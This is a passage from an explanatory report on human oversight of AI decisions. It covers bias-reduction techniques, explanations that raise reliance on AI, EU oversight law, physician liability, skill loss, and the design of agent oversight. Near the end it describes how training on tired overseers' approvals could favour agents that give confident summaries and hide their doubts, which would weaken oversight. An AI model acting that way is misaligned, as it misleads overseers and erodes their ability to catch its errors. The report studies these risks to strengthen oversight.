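| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training got analysts to think about which evidence mattered, but it also seems to have drawn their attention away from the population figures, and it did not make them more accurate. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues consider the better strategy because it uses all the information.

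The analysts without ACH also showed little of the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to reduce. Only four of the 20 whose method the researchers could classify relied solely on supporting evidence, compared with one of 25 in the ACH group, and that difference could be due to chance.

The trial had so few participants that the accuracy gap of about three percentage points in favour of ACH is compatible with anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 29. The task also listed all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have overlooked. Such help may be ACH's main value to a tax reviewer, who receives a file with only one explanation attached. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to do better on a messy one. Their argument is stronger for ACH's scoring rule than for its search for alternative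 explanations.

Using the same experiment, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tried a statistical remedy in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. They adjusted the analysts' probabilities to be consistent with one another and combined several analysts' estimates. This cut the error by 61% without asking the analysts to think differently. However, the method requires several people to judge the same case, and averaging can't remove an error they all share.

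Martha Whitesmith tested the version of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) that the UK Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence agencies, using a case adapted from the US intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The technique had no statistically significant effect on the proportion of participants who showed confirmation bias. However, the trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit, so it can't rule one out. Participants' judgements of credibility depended most on whether they thought someone might be lying.

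In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect and a list of questions they could investigate. Some students learned about ACH and others received general information about biases. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate them, so again there was little bias to remove. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the ACH matrix.

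Older experiments were more favourable. In one with 24 people at the Mitre Corporation, a US research organisation, ACH reduced confirmation bias among those without intelligence experience. It did not help the professionals, partly because they were less biased to begin with. Artner and colleagues also describe two military experiments from 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. ACH may therefore help people who would otherwise settle on the first explanation, which could include a reviewer who has just read a high score.

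### Firm advice and weak evidence

Official advice is much more confident than these results justify. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* says its techniques, which include ACH, "will assist analysts". *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, the chapter that sets out the method, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

Artner and colleagues interviewed US intelligence managers and analysts in 2014 and found that none of the agencies routinely measured how such techniques affected the quality of analysis. Many analysts complained that the techniques took too long. Supporters replied that the techniques save time later, when colleagues edit and discuss a report.

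Some organisations also teach a different method under the name ACH. A 2013 manual from the UK Ministry of Defence asked analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and then add up the scores. Dhami and colleagues point out that this departs from ACH because it counts supporting evidence. Counting that evidence brings the method closer to the correct calculation, but the probabilities of separate pieces of evidence should be multiplied rather than added, and the method still leaves out how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence was considered.

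ACH has better arguments in its favor than its record on accuracy. In a small sample of US intelligence reports, Artner and colleagues found that reports that used structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. A matrix also lets a colleague see how the analyst reached a conclusion. But in a study by Dhami and colleagues, nine of the 25 analysts trained in ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a matrix can misrepresent the analyst's reasoning.

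The tax office could reasonably use a matrix to identify which evidence distinguishes between the explanations, as long as it treats the final count as a reason to check further and accounts for base rates separately. It should not tell a court or a taxpayer that the procedure has removed bias from the decision.

### When an explanation helps a reviewer disagree

An explanation of a model's answer might help a reviewer spot bad reasoning, but it can also give the reviewer a reason to agree. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 proposals for MIT Solve, a programme that runs innovation competitions. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024).

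Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, with or without a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations than those working alone, especially when the recommendation was to reject. Both AI groups made better decisions than the group without AI, but the rationale increased reliance on the AI rather than improving judgement. It may also have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

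A 2026 article from the consultancy Okoone, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, gives a less favourable account of the experiment, reporting that bare recommendations improved agreement with a panel of four experts and that adding a rationale removed this gain. The accounts conflict on whether evaluators who read a rationale did better than those without AI, and the researchers' own summary deserves more weight. Neither account indicates that adding a rationale worked better than a bare recommendation. The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect standard, since nobody knew which proposals would succeed.

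In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues link explanations of an AI's output to negative consultations, in which a person abandons a correct first judgement for the AI's wrong one. They asked 200 people recruited online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the verdict.

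The researchers conclude that transparency can significantly increase negative consultations, but their results do not show that the explanations themselves did so. The correlation between seeing explanations and negative consultations was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The significant results concern how transparent participants felt the AI was. The researchers divided the link between that feeling and negative consultations into three parts:

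- a direct link of −0.255, meaning fewer negative consultations
- a link of 0.211 through greater trust in the AI's competence
- a link of 0.217 through a sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome.

These add up to 0.173, almost the same as the total link with positive consultations (0.174), in which a correct output replaces a wrong first judgement. People who felt they understood the AI therefore followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rated it after finishing the task, so some may have called it clear because they had already decided to follow it.

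Matschak and colleagues had altered some of the data to produce errors, so the AI in this experiment was right about only half of the cars. Following it more often could not be expected to help, but the same increase in reliance on a more accurate system might improve decisions overall.

In 2023 experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. This may explain the disappointing results in the studies of innovations and cars. A fluent case against a proposal does not give the evaluator a quick way to test it, and knowing that a car's brand lowered the estimate does not show what the car is worth.

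A reviewer at the tax office has no way to check an explanation such as "this return resembles earlier cases of undeclared income". A more useful explanation would be "Deposits in March exceed declared sales by £4,200; see page 12 of the bank statement", which the reviewer can check in a minute. If page 12 shows a loan from a relative, the reviewer has found the model's error. However, this explanation directs attention to the evidence that the model used, so the reviewer may still miss a document that the model ignored.

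### AI as the challenger

No office could afford to pay people to argue against every flag, but a language model can do it cheaply. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested a language model that played devil's advocate against an AI's recommendations to groups making decisions. It showed some promise in helping the groups rely on the AI appropriately.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether such a challenger would keep working in daily use. Reviewers would know that the model is instructed to object, just as participants in Nemeth's experiment knew that the advocate's role was assigned. A tax reviewer who sees a fluent objection to all 25 of the day's flags may soon stop reading the objections. The office could reduce this risk by showing an objection only when the model can cite a specific document that conflicts with the flag.

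Another design gives the reviewer reasons for accepting a proposal alongside reasons for rejecting it. Okoone reports that Lane and colleagues suggest testing such systems, but their experiment did not include one. This design would avoid pushing the reviewer in one direction, though two equally long arguments could make an unlikely explanation seem as probable as a likely one.

An agent can also ask for the user's view before giving its own. The food and heart-sound experiments gave mixed evidence on whether this helps, and many analysts in the coin-toss trial gave up a position they had already taken. Matschak and colleagues recommend recording people's first judgement and asking them to justify any change they make after seeing an explanation, but they did not test either safeguard.

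The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research company, tested a chatbot that prompts reflection. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 adults in the UK and the US answered questions designed to trigger well-known biases. One group had no AI, a second could consult a chatbot, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. A fourth group also had to send a message, but its chatbot had instructions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

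One question concerned sunk costs, meaning money that people have spent and can't recover. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room free. Some imagined having paid a non-refundable £300 for the hotel room, others £30. Without AI, the larger payment raised the share who stuck with the hotel by 29 percentage points, compared with 16 points in the group that had to consult the ordinary chatbot. The reflective chatbot did not significantly reduce the effect of the larger payment.

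Direct advice also worked better against outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Participants imagined driving a passenger to the airport by the more reliable of two routes. If bad luck made the passenger miss the flight, many switched to the less reliable route for the next trip. This effect was 32 points without AI. With the ordinary chatbot it was 10 points, significantly smaller than with the reflective one.

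The ordinary chatbot did well here largely because its advice was good, but it made people's choices worse on a question about magazine subscriptions. Companies sometimes add an obviously poor offer, called a decoy, to make an expensive one look attractive. The decoy swayed people who consulted the ordinary chatbot but not people without AI. The chatbot sometimes warned users about the trick and then recommended the expensive option anyway.

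The reflective chatbot's one clear success was making people's answers to two similar moral dilemmas more consistent, perhaps by getting them to notice the similarities. Neither chatbot had a lasting effect on how people responded to sunk costs or decoys, since the groups did not differ significantly on new questions once the AI was gone.

BIT tested people's own biases, and participants did not have to challenge a recommendation from another model. The trial therefore does not show whether a chatbot that asks questions would help a tax reviewer reject a wrong flag. Advice from a second model would help only if that model was right, but good questions might lead the reviewer to recheck the bank statements even when both models were wrong.

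Only 65% of participants who started with the reflective chatbot finished, compared with 94% of those without AI, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to think things over. Tax reviewers required to use such a chatbot couldn't drop out, but they could click through its questions without considering them.

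## What human oversight rules require

Laws on human oversight can make an organisation appoint a reviewer much more easily than they can make the review catch errors. For example, a tax reviewer who clicks through a chatbot's questions without reading them has still formally completed a check. The two main European laws on human oversight are the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

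### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The imaginary tax office might be exempt from these requirements, because a recital to the Act excludes systems that tax authorities use in administrative proceedings from the law-enforcement category.

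The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
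- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

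The rules for remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition, also require at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second person adds little if both compare the same two faces. When the software searches recorded images, Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. This rule might not have protected Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis, because the police also had a witness who had picked him from a line-up, evidence they obtained only because of the match.

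These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them six days before that date. Its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for those in products such as machinery. Systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

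### A duty to be aware of a bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, although overseers may also show confirmation bias or algorithm aversion. The Act's drafting history does not explain this choice.

They find two main problems with the duty. It falls on the provider, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where managers decide how many cases each person checks. The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer over-relied on an output, a regulator would need to know the right decision, which is often unknown.

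A provider could probably meet most of the duty with a warning in the manual and a training session. Vicente and Matute's warnings had mixed results, so there is little reason to expect much from this approach. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends dashboards that explain the system's output, but explanations can make users rely more on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

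Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and want both providers and deployers held accountable. The delay gives the standards bodies time to do this. The standards could, for example, require deployers to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch, so that regulators have more than training records to inspect.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

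Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as refusing a loan can. An organisation may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

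Article 22's conditions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender that pays a clerk to confirm 400 automated refusals a day, at just over a minute each, can therefore argue that a human made every decision and that the article does not apply. Its applicants would have fewer rights to challenge their refusals than if the lender had openly automated the same decisions.

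*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" algorithmic decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to judge the case. Some may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. Many discrimination risks are therefore similar whether or not a person signs the decision.

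Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on that score.

This test fits the experimental evidence better because it concerns how much the score influenced the decision, not just whether a person was involved. But an applicant or regulator still has to show how strongly the lender relied on the score, and a high rate of agreement between the score and the lender's decisions would not prove strong reliance.

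### The argument behind the rules

The case for requiring human review can be set out as an argument:

1. The reviewer can recognise an error in the output.
2. The reviewer has time to look for one.
3. The reviewer judges independently of the output.
4. The reviewer has the power to overrule the system.
5. Human review will therefore catch the system's serious errors.

All four premises have to hold in the same case. If each held in 80% of cases and their failures were independent, all four would hold in 41%. Overworked reviewers probably fall short in several ways at once, which would raise that figure to at most 80%.

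The premises largely overlap with the four conditions for medical oversight mentioned earlier: knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen (2026) proposed these conditions and, according to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, want hospitals to plan for them from a system's purchase until its retirement instead of relying on each clinician's vigilance.

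Overseers often lack the knowledge they need. The Regulatory Review reports that clinicians often fail to identify flawed or biased models even when they have tools meant to expose the flaws. Training may help, and Price tells Michigan Law about a programme that teaches clinicians what to look for, but many practising doctors qualified before such courses existed. The EU has weakened its general training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU has kept the stricter duty to train people who oversee high-risk systems.

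Time is also scarce, especially in the poorly funded hospitals where Price expects the pressure to be greatest. Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum time per case. If the tax office flagged twice as many files without hiring anyone, its reviewers would have the same formal powers but 15 minutes for each file instead of 30.

None of the four conditions guarantees independent judgement. A reviewer who knows the system well, has an hour for each case and holds full authority can still interpret the evidence in light of a score they have already seen. The Lahore physicians scored lower when given flawed suggestions, despite their AI training. Article 14 addresses this problem only through reviewers' awareness of it. It does not require them to record a judgement before they see the output, or to work from evidence that the system did not select.

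Most overseers have the formal power to overrule a system. Whether they use it depends on the consequences they face for doing so, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid case, where rejecting the AI's warning meant extra paperwork.

### When oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the human who checks the output.

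Suppose critics oppose the tax office's model because it wrongly flags restaurants, but the office wins approval to buy it partly by promising that a person will review every flag. If the reviewers then uphold a quarter of the false positives, those errors remain. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

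In *Who's really in the loop*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) similarly consider human oversight in healthcare more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection. They add that a single reviewer may miss harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. This may be partly because a reviewer sees one case at a time. An error rate twice as high for elderly migrant women, for example, can go unnoticed if each decision looks plausible.

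Green proposes moving from human to institutional oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises the proposal as requiring an institution to justify and evaluate its use of a system, and then submit it to democratic review and approval. Green would also require evidence that people can perform the planned oversight. This puts the burden on those who choose the system, who can reject or change it. The proposal would also delay some useful systems, and it suits public bodies better than private lenders.

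Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame and so protecting the system and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light on their control panel had led them to think that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

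The two criticisms are related. A promise of human review helps an organisation introduce a weak system, and when the system fails, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame.

### What a human reviewer still provides

Defenders of human review can accept much of this and still argue that review has purposes besides catching errors. In *Cautious optimism*, which reports public views on medical AI, one participant wanted a human always involved in healthcare "to ensure accountability and contextual understanding", while others accepted automation for some decisions. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* adds that clinicians can use their own experience and a patient's situation to interpret data.

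The reply is strongest for appeals. A restaurant owner who contests a tax decision can bring evidence that was missing from the model's data. The official who hears the appeal has a specific claim to check, and may have more time for it than a reviewer with 25 files a day. But appeals miss many errors, because people have to know about a decision, understand it and have the means to challenge it, and nobody appeals when the model overlooks a fraud.

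Accountability is harder to defend as a reason for routine review. It is useful to have someone who must explain a decision and correct any mistake, but that person must have had enough control to prevent it. A manager who gives reviewers only a minute per case should answer for the result. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* likewise suggests that organisations may share liability if they deploy unsafe tools or fail to train staff, and that developers can be liable for flawed systems.

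### The legal risk of overruling an AI

The law can also discourage the independent judgement that oversight rules depend on. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes mock-juror research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main experiment had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a patient, or a patient's family, suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

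When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025). In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, also significantly more than when it had missed it. The radiologist's mistake was the same in each version. Participants were not significantly less likely to side with the plaintiff when the AI had agreed with the radiologist than when no AI was used.

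In both cases, the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. A doctor who correctly rejects a false alarm has no missed disease to be sued over, so the experiment does not show that overruling an AI is risky on average. But doctors have to decide before they know who is right. Suppose a radiologist thinks each of 100 flags has a 2% chance of being correct. Following them all would mean 98 unnecessary follow-up tests to find two cancers. The radiologist has a legal reason to order the tests whether or not that is good for patients, and Bernstein expects more of this "defensive medicine".

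Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When researchers gave jurors the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it labels normal that contain an abnormality, 34.0% sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 56.4% in the lung case. That rate matters most when both the doctor and the AI have missed the abnormality, so these figures are poor evidence of how much disclosing error rates would help a doctor who overruled a correct flag.

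Jurors also care about procedure. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought a radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read a scan only once, with the AI's flag already present, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. The radiologist's conclusion was equally wrong in both cases. This gives doctors a reason to form a judgement first, if they have time. The study does not show that the extra reading improves their decisions, and physicians who judged first in the heart-sound trial did no better.

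In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, who runs a large malpractice insurer, warns that a doctor may also face legal trouble for following AI advice that departs from standard care. He has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits so far, and the mock jurors had fewer details than a real jury would, so nobody yet knows how courts will treat these cases.

Public attitudes seem to place doctors in Elish's crumple zone. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield physicians when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance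 data. A shield could make doctors freer to reject bad AI advice, but if it also covered doctors who accept outputs without reading them, it would remove one of their reasons to check.

### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-designed review can deteriorate as reviewers lose practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": operators get less practice, but still have to take over in the rare, difficult cases the system cannot handle. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

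Some of the most direct medical evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. When experienced doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before the centres introduced it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

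AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, also warns of this loss of skill after prolonged use. Mitchell and colleagues cite further evidence, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That study is weaker support, because less mental effort during a task does not prove a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill.

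If these effects are common, a test of human oversight done when a system first goes into use will become outdated. Reviewers who catch 45% of a model's errors today might catch 30% after five years, and their review could then start to lower accuracy even if the model had not changed. The tax office could slow this decline by having reviewers judge some files without seeing scores, which its random audits already require.

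### Designing agents for their overseers

Oversight is harder with agents, which can take hundreds of steps while their users try to supervise them and do a job at the same time. Users get so many permission requests that they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also cite experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

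Careless approvals could then affect the agent's training. Suppose a tired overseer approves 90% of plans that come with a short, confident summary, but only 70% of equally good plans that come with a full account of the doubts. If the developer treats approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries, which make errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but have not measured it in a deployed system.

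They want developers and employers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their main proposals address different parts of the problem:

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| The overseer adopts the agent's view | Record a decision before seeing the agent's; ask what evidence would change it |
| Too many requests for approval | Define what the agent may do alone; group related actions into one review |
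| Attention fades unnoticed | Track whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant; plant known errors |
| Tiredness | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI |
| Pressure to approve | Choose overseers who do not benefit from approval; remove targets for output |

Breaks, rotation and separate roles have an advantage over warnings because they do not depend on overseers noticing that their judgement has declined. Monitoring is riskier. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can become less useful once people are judged by it. For example, a reviewer who knows the software times each review can leave a file open while doing something else.

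Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs would help. They agree, but say these cannot relieve a tired overseer. The third is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences may reward whatever weakens oversight.

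The proposals draw on earlier research, but nobody has tested them together, and some of their parts have produced mixed results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most studies of AI oversight use artificial checking tasks or are largely conceptual, and that researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI at work. An employer could start by introducing one change at a time, such as grouped approvals, in randomly chosen teams, then comparing how many planted errors each team catches.
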